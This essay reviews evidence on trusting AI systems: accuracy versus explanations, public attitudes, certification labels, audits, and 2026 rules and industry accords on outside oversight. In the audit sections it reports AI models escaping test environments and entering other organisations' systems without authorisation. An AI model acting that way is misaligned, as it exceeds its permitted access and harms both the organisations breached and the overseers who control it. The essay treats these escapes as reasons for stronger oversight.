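Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard accept that accuracy matters, but deny that a more accurate system necessarily makes patients healthier, because doctors decide what to do with its output and may decide badly. People, and experts in particular, tend to reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make even a minor mistake, especially when the algorithm seems opaque to them. An accurate system that doctors ignore might therefore help patients less than a weaker one that they understand. Using London's phrase against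 him, they suggest that a preference for accurate black boxes could itself be a "lethal prejudice". But they do not cite a trial in which patients did better with a less accurate, more understandable system.

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, gathers experimental evidence for a similar view. In one study, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was right 86% of the time. They scored 53.9%, slightly worse than people without help, who scored 55.5%, because they kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where the AI disagreed. In another study, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate did worse than those whose AI was 75% accurate, apparently because they put in less effort.

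So people can waste good advice either by ignoring it or by no longer thinking for themselves. Explanations would not necessarily help. Buijsman concedes that the usual kinds have improved decisions little or not at all, which he blames on their failure to make AI understandable. He sees more promise in a few studies of explanations designed to make the AI's answers easier to check. In another experiment, people solved puzzles with a chatbot that gave some of them only answers and others explanations as well. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, even after it became less accurate.

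These experiments most directly support testing people and machines together. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes counting the performance of such teams as one more indicator of reliability. Schmidt and Blatt go further and say that reliability belongs to the whole process by which a particular person forms a belief. In their example, a robot's screen labels an object "door, 100%". A novice takes this as certain, while an engineer who knows the robot's limits looks again. The same output is therefore part of a reliable process for the engineer but not for the novice. London had already called for trials that compare AI with standard care and measure what happens to patients, so Schmidt and Blatt's point counts less against him than against people who rely on accuracy scores alone.

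Buijsman's own solution is to use opaque AI where people can still explain the final decision without it. One system he describes suggests tests for patients who may have sepsis but leaves the diagnosis to doctors, who can justify it from the test results. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI examined each scan separately, and the clinic called a woman back if either flagged something suspicious. This took less of radiologists' time than the usual two human readings and improved detection. An insurer can similarly let software approve straightforward claims and send the rest to an employee, who assesses them without its help and can explain any refusal.

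A bank could do the same with loans. Refused applicants would then get reasons from the officer who refused them, and the network's reasoning would matter much less to them. But if the network approved people from the south of the city far more often than people from the north, mostly northerners would face the officer's scrutiny. A supervisor would still need to compare the network's approval rates across groups.

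### Who answers for an instrument nobody understands?

In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) raises an objection that even excellent test results would not answer. Modern scientists can't check all of one another's work, so they have to trust colleagues who can be held responsible for it. A biologist may use an instrument she doesn't understand because its designers understand it and can explain and take responsibility for how it works. Koskinen argues that no one understands a large neural network well enough to do the same.

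She gives the example of a small printed patch that looks to people like a jumble of psychedelic colours. When researchers put it in a photograph, image classifiers labelled the image a toaster, whatever else was in it. The researchers had a theory about why this worked, but the reason is not entirely clear. Koskinen agrees that computational reliabilism describes well how scientists use opaque AI. She objects that it gives grounds for relying on a program but provides nobody who can take informed responsibility for the program's choices, some of which involve moral judgements.

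Peters (2024) replies in *Living with Uncertainty* that by this standard nobody could trust human scientists either. A radiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan can point to the plaques she saw, her training and her record of correct diagnoses. She can't know everything that influenced her judgement, yet her colleagues reasonably trust her. Peters thinks AI developers can offer much the same evidence, using software to highlight the relevant part of the scan. Developers also choose the training data, try to make the model fail, and retrain it if it relies on irrelevant features, so they can take responsibility for much of what it does.

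Koskinen answered an earlier version of this argument by saying that scientists can publish everything others need to judge whether a conclusion is valid, while explanation software can't provide this for an AI's classifications. Peters responds that scientists' accounts of their own reasoning may be incomplete too, and that trust can come in degrees.

Peters seems right about responsibility. A developer can answer for releasing a model, just as a drug company can answer for selling a drug whose mechanism nobody knows. But Peters requires more than tests. One of his five conditions for trusting developers is that their explanations be plausible, consistent and sufficiently faithful to the model, and he leaves scientists and developers to settle what counts as sufficient. As the lending example showed, a plausible explanation that agrees with a model 90% of the time can still give the wrong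 reason.

The dispute matters less when scientists can check a result by other means. Durán describes how researchers used an AI system to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Doctors can put a drug through the same trials whether a person or an AI suggested it. If an AI sorts a million images and nobody reviews the results, there is no second check, and Koskinen's worry is much stronger.

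### What certifiers and regulators ask to see

Hardly any patient could run 3,000 tests herself. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that most people need certifiers, expert institutions that assess systems against recognised standards. They think certifiers need more than test results, so developers should also give them a "construction model" that sets out the main components and design choices, the problems the developers expect and what they have done about them. They cite Alvarado's *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (2024), which argues that a certifier needs some information like this to know what kinds of error are possible.

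Their example is a robot that maps radiation for the police. It is designed to map radiation from solid objects, so its map may mislead officers in a laboratory contaminated by a spill. If a certifier tested it only with solid sources, it could pass every test without her discovering this limitation, which the developers could easily explain to her. She has to know enough about the robot to choose the right tests, even if she doesn't understand every calculation inside it.

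Medical device regulators take a broadly similar approach. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina without a specialist reading them. Its maker had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites, where it caught about 87% of the cases it was meant to find and correctly cleared about 90% of the other patients. The regulator therefore did not require perfect accuracy. Makers of most AI devices have not had to provide evidence as strong as this trial.

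In 2024 the American, Canadian and British regulators published joint principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The regulators call for clear information about a device's purpose, development and performance, and about its logic "when available". They thus generally expect disclosure, and treat understanding the model as desirable. American makers can ask their regulator to approve planned changes to a model in advance, along with the tests that each new version must pass. This partly addresses the problem that test results for an old version may not hold for a new one.

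American law lets explanation replace testing in one area. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises doctors is exempt from regulation as a medical device if the doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. The exemption makes sense for a program that applies a published guideline, because a doctor can look the guideline up. It would be risky for a complex model, because a doctor might accept wrong advice that came with a plausible reason, and no regulator would have tested how often that happens.

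## What makes the public willing to trust an AI system?

Medical regulators give more weight to evidence that an AI device works than to an understanding of how it works. Researchers have used surveys, experiments and citizens' juries to test whether the public shares these priorities. Their results show what makes people trust a system, which isn't always what makes it trustworthy.

### Accuracy or explanations

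*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, 170 Americans rated how important it was that each of twenty uses of AI be explainable, "even if it performs accurately". The median rating was 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, with parole decisions at 5 and organising photos at 2. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that made the decision and AI that only advised a person. Representative samples from both countries later gave average ratings of about 3.7.

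People rated explanations as more important when the stakes were higher and when a resource, such as vaccines, was scarce. The AI's accuracy made little difference to these ratings. People considered explanations more than moderately important whether the AI was right 60% or 90% of the time.

The researchers then asked participants to choose, using a slider, between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the reverse. On average they leaned towards accuracy, and slightly more so when stakes were high or resources scarce. High stakes make people value explanations more and also give them up more readily, because a patient who might die has reason to care more about both explanations and accuracy, but most of all about getting the right diagnosis.

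The lean towards accuracy was modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation, and stakes barely affected it. In the largest study, where each of 1,344 Americans saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity, high stakes shifted the average by 0.06 standard deviations. Nussberger and colleagues also concede that defining accuracy as making fewer mistakes may have tilted answers towards accuracy. The ends of the slider were also extreme. Few people would want an AI that is never accurate, however well it explained itself, so the answers are weak evidence of how much explanation people would give up for a small improvement in accuracy.

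*The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement* examined what more than 3,000 Germans value in algorithms for policing and health care. It used conjoint designs, which estimate how much each feature matters from people's choices between imaginary options that differ in several features at once. Participants were willing to give up transparency and stakeholder involvement in the design for small gains in effectiveness.

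Two British citizens' juries gave a more mixed answer. Each had 18 members, who spent five days on the question and then voted on three AI systems that differed in accuracy and explainability. The jurors favoured accuracy in two healthcare scenarios, but valued explainability at least as much in two scenarios outside health care. Thirty-six people can't represent a country, but their views were better informed than answers to a short online survey.

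The jurors' reasons are more informative than the vote count. They favoured accuracy because of the effect of decisions on people's lives and the efficiency of services. They favoured explanations because people could learn from a decision and improve their prospects, and because humans could find and correct bias. An explanation seems most useful to someone who can act on it. A rejected job applicant who learns which qualification she lacked can get it, whereas a patient mainly needs a correct diagnosis.

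The evidence so far concerns what people say they want. *Preference for explainable AI* summarises an experiment in which participants assessed loans and could choose whether to see an AI's prediction and the explanation for it. Some received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others received a dollar only if the loan was repaid. Those whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to look at the prediction but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation, particularly when the researchers presented it as a way to check the model's use of sensitive features.

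These participants were in the lender's position, and applicants would probably have chosen differently. A lender who wants an accurate forecast may prefer not to learn that it depends on race. If only bank staff can ask for explanations, they may not ask for the ones that matter most to applicants.

### How strongly are explanations linked to trust?

In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust. Squaring this figure suggests that explainability accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. They call the link "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others, but it is weak by the scale they quote.

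The results behind this average also vary considerably. Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78% of this variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Their figures imply that the true correlation could be close to zero in some settings and nearly 0.4 in others. This is unsurprising, since the studies covered different kinds of explanations, from heatmaps to written reasons, and users with very different levels of expertise.

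Readers have reason to treat even the average with caution. Some of the paper's figures differ slightly from page to page. A third of the studies measured trust through interviews and observation, which are hard to convert into a correlation. Atf and Lewis searched only computer science publications and focused on AI other than the generative kind behind chatbots.

A more basic limit is that more trust isn't necessarily better, as the used-car experiment showed. A correlation between explanations and trust would look the same whether the systems were good or bad.

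### What a certification label does

The most direct evidence about institutions comes from experiments with labels that tell the public somebody has checked a system. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) asked 302 Swiss people to rate their trust in AI systems from 0 to 100. They then introduced a real label for digital services, which companies can earn by passing an outside audit against 35 criteria, and asked people to rate the same systems again as if the systems had the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses, such as diagnosis and lending, and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes ones, such as recommending music.

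No control group rated the systems twice without seeing a label, so some of the increase may have come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find. In separate interviews with 12 people, Scharowski and colleagues learned that a label's wording can also mislead. Only 2 of the 12 found that "fair user interaction", one of the label's four headings, covered what they had expected. Some interviewees noticed that the label didn't report how often an AI was right, and worried that it could encourage "blind trust".

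In *Beyond Black Boxes*, De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) supplied the missing control group by showing a label to some people and not others. Their main example was MyJob, an imaginary system that decides which job applicants get an interview. In their largest experiment, with 846 people in Britain, a label raised people's belief in a system's competence by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale and made them more willing to use it. The effect was about the same at high and low stakes. In an earlier experiment with 232 people, recruited mostly through social media, the same label had an effect of 2.6 points. The difference between the two results is a good reason not to rely on small convenience samples.

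In that earlier experiment, some people saw a simpler label, while others saw one that also listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The list raised belief in MyJob's competence by a further 0.55 points, although it contained no evidence that MyJob met the requirements. In the largest experiment, people who had seen a labelled system trusted an unlabelled one less. This could push companies to seek certification, which would be useful if good systems got labels and bad ones didn't. But if companies could buy a label, labelling would penalise honest developers who hadn't bought one.

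MyJob doesn't exist, so the experiments show that a label can create trust in a system that nobody has audited. Under the test that Jacovi and colleagues proposed, trust based on a label is warranted only if a system that became less trustworthy would lose the label. Whether it would depends on how good the auditors are, which a survey of the public can't measure.

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports that labelling an AI system with a seal generally had no effect on people's trust in it, but that people trusted the system more if they trusted the institution that issued the seal. Interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) liked the idea of a central body issuing labels, though some worried that technical measurements would overwhelm ordinary users.

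Participants in Wischnewski and colleagues' study most wanted the seal that reported a formal verification, although they understood it least. A formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has some property for every possible input. For example, it might show that an investment program never recommends a risky portfolio to a cautious client. Tests can only sample the possible inputs, so a proof is much better evidence that the system has that property.

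*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a mathematical proof that an AI adviser works correctly would win people's trust. The study asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it an adviser should invest for them. One group had an AI adviser and no further information. A second was told that TÜV, a well-known German testing organisation, had certified the AI, and a third that the AI had been mathematically proven to work correctly. The last group had a certified human adviser.

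| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | How well people felt they understood the adviser (1 to 5) | Average investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no information | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,700 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,500 |
| AI, formally verified | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,700 |

The differences in trust and in money among the three AI advisers were small enough to be due to chance. The proof did make people feel they understood the AI better, although it contained no information about how the AI chose investments. People have a similar illusion of understanding about human judges.

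Investment results affected trust much more than the mathematical guarantee did. Tausch and colleagues told half of the participants that their investments had gained 10% a year over five years and the other half that they had lost 3% a year, and the two groups' trust ratings differed substantially. A single outcome like this may reflect the market as much as the adviser.

Certification may have failed here because the description was unusually frank. Participants read that the certificate "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". De Almeida and colleagues instead described a panel of experts who had verified that the system met criteria for trustworthy AI. If this explains the difference, labels that state their limits may persuade fewer people. The participants were also investing imaginary money, so even this experiment did not measure how people act when real money is at stake.

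### What people say about regulators and auditors

For Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, more than 48,000 people in 47 countries answered questions about AI. The University of Melbourne ran the survey, and KPMG, which sells auditing services, helped to pay for it. Seventy per cent thought AI needed regulation. When the researchers listed eight safeguards and asked whether each would make people more willing to trust an AI system, large majorities agreed every time:

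- The most popular was a right to keep one's data out of the system, at 86%.
- Monitoring of accuracy and the ability of humans to overrule the system both scored 84%.
- Clear accountability when something goes wrong scored 82%.
- Assurance by an independent third party came last, at 74%.

Respondents could agree with every item on such a list without giving anything up, so the percentages are weak evidence of what they would give up to get any of them. The low score for independent assurance is awkward for supporters of auditing, but 74% is still a large majority, and some respondents may not have known what such assurance involves.

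Gillespie and colleagues also built a statistical model of what predicts trust in AI. The best predictor combined the belief that current rules are enough to make AI safe with the belief that companies, governments and other organisations will use it in the public interest. Its weight was 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expecting benefits from AI and 0.11 for knowing about it. On its face, this strongly supports the argument from institutions.

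But these answers all came from the same people at the same time, so the model can't show which belief came first. Someone who likes AI may assume the rules are adequate. In the survey, 43% of respondents considered the safeguards adequate, but 83% knew of no law or policy on AI in their own country. Many of those who called the safeguards adequate must therefore have done so without knowing of any such rules. Their trust is closer to what Giddens called faith in expert systems than to trust based on evidence.

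People also trust some overseers more than others. *AI Governance*, a report by the American organisation Fathom, describes a national poll in which 71% trusted independent experts to govern AI, 61% trusted technology companies and 51% trusted federal agencies. *New Poll*, Fathom's announcement of the results, notes that state lawmakers were considering a system of independent verification at the time. In a separate survey experiment with 3,002 people, respondents gave companies credit for having their AI audited, but gave them more credit for using outside auditors than for auditing themselves.

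This fits Wischnewski and colleagues' finding that a seal increases trust in an AI system among people who trust the seal's issuer. It also supports Herrera and Calderón's admission that institutions can give AI only as much credibility as they already have. In the United States, a government regulator's approval may do less to build public trust in AI than approval from a panel of independent experts.

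### The missing comparison

None of these results directly compares explanations with outside oversight. Nussberger and colleagues compared explanations with accuracy, the label experiments compared labels with other labels or with none, and none of the eight safeguards in the global survey was an explanation. The correlation of 0.20 for explanations and the weight of 0.62 for institutions aren't comparable either, because the first relates a feature of AI systems to people's trust in them, while the second relates people's attitudes to one another.

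Medical studies have compared how oversight and accuracy affect trust. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026) reports that accuracy mattered most to the people polled. A clinician's presence made them 18.4% more likely to choose a visit that involved AI, and approval by the Food and Drug Administration also increased their confidence. In another experiment, people chose between AI devices with different information on their labels. Regulatory approval, high performance and supervision by a healthcare provider each raised the likelihood of trust by 14% to 19%, so approval increased trust about as much as high performance did.

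Researchers could compare transparency and oversight directly by giving people advice from the same AI systems, showing some people the systems' reasons and others an independent inspector's verdict, and recording when they followed the advice. Some of the systems would have to be faulty, and the inspector would have to miss some of the faults, as real inspectors do. Otherwise the experiment could show whether reasons or verdicts made people more trusting, but not which helped them trust the right systems.

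## What do audits and certificates for AI check?

A label can raise people's trust in an AI system that nobody has examined, so the label's worth depends on what an examiner checked before awarding it. In an audit, the examiner compares a system or a company with stated criteria and reports a verdict. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) warns that terms like "audit", "red-teaming" and "impact assessment" risk losing their meaning because people treat them as synonyms. Red-teamers try to make a system misbehave, and impact assessors predict whom it could harm. Their findings can be useful evidence in an audit, but a system can't fail a red-teaming exercise unless somebody decided beforehand what would count as failure.

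### An audit from start to finish

Suppose a bank hires an auditor to examine the neural network that decides on its loans.

1. *Scope.* They agree that she will examine the current version of the network, as the bank uses it for personal loans. She will not look at mortgages.
2. *Criteria.* The network must predict defaults at least as well as the bank's old scorecard. It must also approve applicants from the north of the city at no less than 80% of the rate for applicants from the south.
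3. *Evidence.* She runs 10,000 past applications through the network, half from each side of the city. It predicts defaults better than the scorecard did. It approves 60% of the southerners and 42% of the northerners. She then gives the northerners southern addresses, changing nothing else, and their approval rate rises to 54%.
4. *Verdict.* The network passes on accuracy and fails on approval rates, because 42 is only 70% of 60. Addresses alone account for 12 of the 18 percentage points between the two groups.
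5. *Publication.* The bank's directors receive the full report, and the public gets a short summary.
6. *Follow-up.* The bank removes addresses from the data and retrains the network. The auditor repeats her tests, since the network may be able to infer where people live from other details.

The same network would have passed if the criteria had covered only accuracy, or if the bank had talked her into a threshold of 70%. Someone who hears only that the network "passed an audit" can't tell which criteria and threshold the audit used.

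Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes the same problem from the auditor's side. If an evaluator accepts a narrow scope and writes a favourable report, customers may take it as an endorsement of the whole system. She wants reports to state what the auditor left out. Her point holds even though she runs a firm that sells AI audits and so has a commercial interest in stricter standards.

Auditing a lending model is fairly simple because it does one job. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a way of auditing the companies that build "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Some of them work for organisations that already assess such systems. They want the scope to cover four kinds of risk:

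- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour by the system
- theft of models or of users' data
- wider social effects, such as addiction to AI

For each of these, the auditor would first check whether the company's claims are true. She would then compare its systems and practices with its published safety policies, the law and industry best practice. This comparison matters because a company that claims very little can easily pass the first check.

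Brundage and colleagues also want the verdict to include a grade from 1 to 4 for how sure the auditor is. At the lower grades, the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust, while at grade 4 she could rule out deception by the company about anything important. Brundage and colleagues place the best current audits of frontier companies at grade 1, which means these audits still depend partly on the companies' honesty. They recommend grade 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at grades 3 or 4.

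### Who does the checking

The bank could have used its own staff. Internal auditors know the system well and can warn of problems early, but their employer can ignore them. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored its own staff's concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before those models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

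In a contracted audit, the company hires outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include several of the largest developers, says its members may use them to check the company's tests of what a model can do and its safeguards against any dangers those tests reveal. The Forum recommends this only "where appropriate", which leaves the choice to the developer.

Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually negotiate a separate contract for each assessment and rarely publish the terms. A developer can influence when the assessment takes place, what it covers and whether anyone else sees the result. The developer usually also pays for the work, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

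Fully independent auditors don't need the company's permission. For example, academics could send a bank invented applications that differ only in the address and publish the results. But they see only what any customer could see. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments of AI are limited in this way, and public information seldom includes details such as the exact conditions of a company's own tests. A regulator with the legal power to demand records can be both independent and well informed, which contracted auditors and outside academics can't quite be.

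### Models, companies and systems in use

The auditor in the example examined a model, but the model is only one part of how the bank decides on loans. Other software may fill in missing details before an application reaches the network, and a loan officer may decide borderline cases afterwards. If the software enters an income of zero whenever someone leaves the box blank, even a faultless network will turn down people who can easily afford the loan.

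An audit of the deployed system would include the software and the officer. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) developed a framework for outside audits, tried it on a tool that a public agency uses to allocate resources, and interviewed six experts about the framework. They found early evidence that it can detect problems specific to one system, which standard tests might miss.

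In other audits, the auditor examines the company, asking who can approve a release, whether staff report incidents and how the company protects its models from theft. Brundage and colleagues consider this essential for frontier developers because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. Recent incidents support this view. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. An auditor who examined only Anthropic's public products would have had no reason to look at those test environments.

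Company audits have their own weakness, because a bank can follow its procedures exactly and still end up with a bad model if the procedures are poor. Shapiro made a similar complaint about the bodies that oversee human professionals.

### What a certificate adds

A certifier applies a published standard, rather than criteria the bank and its auditor devised, so two banks with the same certificate have met the same requirements. The certifier should also be accredited, meaning that another body has checked that it is competent and impartial. A bank that passes can display a mark, which the certifier can withdraw if the bank later falls short.

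What a certificate shows depends on the standard. Several large AI companies hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It covers, for example, how an organisation assigns responsibility, assesses risks and keeps records. It sets no minimum accuracy for any model, so the certificate is evidence about the organisation and only indirectly about its products.

Newer schemes also test the product. Desai describes a joint scheme from the professional body for American accountants and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). The scheme combines an established examination of a company's internal controls with technical tests of its agents, and certifiers repeat the tests every quarter.

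Even three months may be too long. Brundage and colleagues warn that a verdict on a frontier system can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company adjusts the model or people find new uses for it. They propose that auditors list the assumptions behind each verdict, and that the verdict lapse automatically when any of them stops being true. Auditors could thoroughly review slow-moving matters such as governance at regular intervals. A new release or a serious accident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor whatever changes daily. This would address the worry that a company can replace its model overnight and keep the old certificate, but the auditor would need a permanent connection to the company's systems.

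### The rules in December 2026

Few of the current arrangements oblige an AI company to let an outsider check its work.

| Arrangement | Who checks | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "high-risk" systems | Usually the developer, sometimes an outside certifier | Binding, but the duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor, every year | Binding on frontier developers |
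| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors on a state register | Binding on auditors |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody yet | Orders a study of licences for auditors |
| US executive order of June 2026 | The federal government, before release | Voluntary |
| White House accord of September 2026 | An auditor the company hires | Voluntary |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act will require a conformity assessment before a developer can sell a high-risk system there. This assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. The developer then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, which is also used on products such as toys and kettles.

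A system can carry the CE mark without any outsider having examined it. Under Article 43 of the EU's AI Act, developers carry out the assessment themselves for some systems the Act classes as high-risk, including those used for judging people's creditworthiness, hiring and marking exams. They review their quality controls and technical documents, and confirm that they built the system as the documents describe. An outside certifier, called a notified body, must take part in assessing some biometric systems, and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. The notified body's certificate lasts at most four or five years, and the body can suspend or withdraw it sooner.

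Only the developer checks a lending model before it gets a CE mark, though a loan applicant who saw the mark would probably assume that an outsider had checked it. National authorities can later demand the developer's documents and order a faulty system off the market. This gives developers some reason to assess their own systems honestly, if the authorities check often enough.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, partly because the detailed technical standards were late. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists by name, including lending and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The delay is understandable, since assessors need detailed criteria, but until the duties apply,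 the Act gives a refused applicant no assurance that anyone has assessed the model.

General-purpose models, like those behind chatbots, come under different rules. Their developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that the code specifies when a developer needs an independent assessment.

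### American states

Illinois requires outside audits of frontier developers, though Congress does not. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* summarises laws that Illinois, California and Virginia passed in 2026. The Coalition is an advocacy group that advised legislators in Illinois and testified in favour of outside scrutiny elsewhere, so it has reason to present the laws as a success.

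The Illinois law requires frontier developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to update it and undergo an independent audit every year. It also sets rules for the auditor's access to the company and for publishing the results. Because the law addresses catastrophic risks, a developer could get a clean report even if a bank using its model was rejecting people it should have accepted.

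California has concentrated on the auditors. Under SB 813, a state agency is to convene working groups that will write standards and procedures for them. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out AI audits. This resembles the licensing of surgeons, except that experts still disagree about what a competent AI auditor needs to know. Virginia has only ordered a commission to recommend a licensing law, which legislators may consider in early 2027.

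The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI proposed writing the Illinois law and two others, from California and New York, into federal law in its June 2026 blueprint.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a short document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Mascellino describes the four layers of control that they agreed to:

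1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

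Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Duball notes that the administration announced no means of enforcing it. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

In early December the companies agreed to the deadlines listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so the committee may well review the company's compliance before it has an auditor's report.

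Somewhat oddly, the companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have standards for the auditors to apply, and they will write those standards themselves. A new auditor could help write them, but she would then be judging her own work. Desai warns against firms that assess controls they helped to design.

It isn't clear what the auditors in Trump's AI accord with tech executives are meant to check. According to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026), the accord asks them to assess whether a company's control and monitoring systems are working as intended. That is an audit of the company, which an accounting firm might be able to do. But the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says their task is to "monitor model safety".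 That would require people who can test models and keep testing them over time. Desai adds that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore meet its commitment by hiring a team of specialists for a year or by buying a two-week review.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a much closer form of inspection, in which AI companies would give outside teams "employee-like access" so that those teams can verify whether the companies are keeping to their safety practices and commitments (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) includes such evaluators in an outline for legislation. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that OpenAI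 backs, would also require developers to embed outside evaluators.

An embedded evaluator could have noticed a model escaping from its test environment the week it happened, whereas an annual auditor might have read about it months later in the company's records, if the company had kept any. But checking whether a company honours its commitments achieves little if those commitments are weak. Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for years may also come to share the staff's point of view.

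### An industry standards body

Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, suggested in July 2026 that the United States set up a standards body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation, funded by American brokerage firms, that writes rules for them, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release, according to a CNN report that Rubio-Licht cites.

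Such a body could write one set of criteria for every company, which would fill the largest gap in the White House accord. It could also pay for expertise that a government agency might struggle to hire. The danger is that companies will write rules they find easy to meet. FINRA has some protection against this because a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules. The law also requires nearly all brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA. An AI standards body without similar legal backing would have little power over a company that disliked its verdict.

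Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that inspects American accounting firms. It could revoke the accreditation of bad auditors, and the government would approve its standards. Private auditors would examine the AI companies, and the new body would focus on whether those auditors do their job.

Elon Musk has suggested that companies, including several Chinese developers, test each other's models before release. Rivals have the skill and the motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them, and few companies would want to show a competitor an unreleased model.

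### Testing by the government

In a third approach, the government does the testing. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. The National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to qualify, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

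The government has some advantages that no private auditor can match. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* mentions classified intelligence, secure computers and expertise in defending against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. To judge whether a model could help someone build such a weapon, an examiner needs to know how one is built, and most of the people who know that work for governments.

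But the tests are narrow. *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (Axios, 2026) describes the policy as focused more on cybersecurity and national security than on the broader safety of AI, so a model that discriminated against loan applicants could pass. Outsiders also find it hard to judge what passing means. The government and the companies agreed on a further voluntary framework after a White House meeting in August, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the rules are not public. Keeping the details of a bioweapons test secret makes sense. If the criteria are also secret, though, the public has to trust the government's verdict without knowing what a model must do to pass.

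### What happens after a failure

Testing AI systems is technically difficult no matter who does it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest and notice risks that a company's own staff would miss. It also cautions that evaluations often fail to measure what they are meant to, and that it is hard to predict how people will use a system once it is available.

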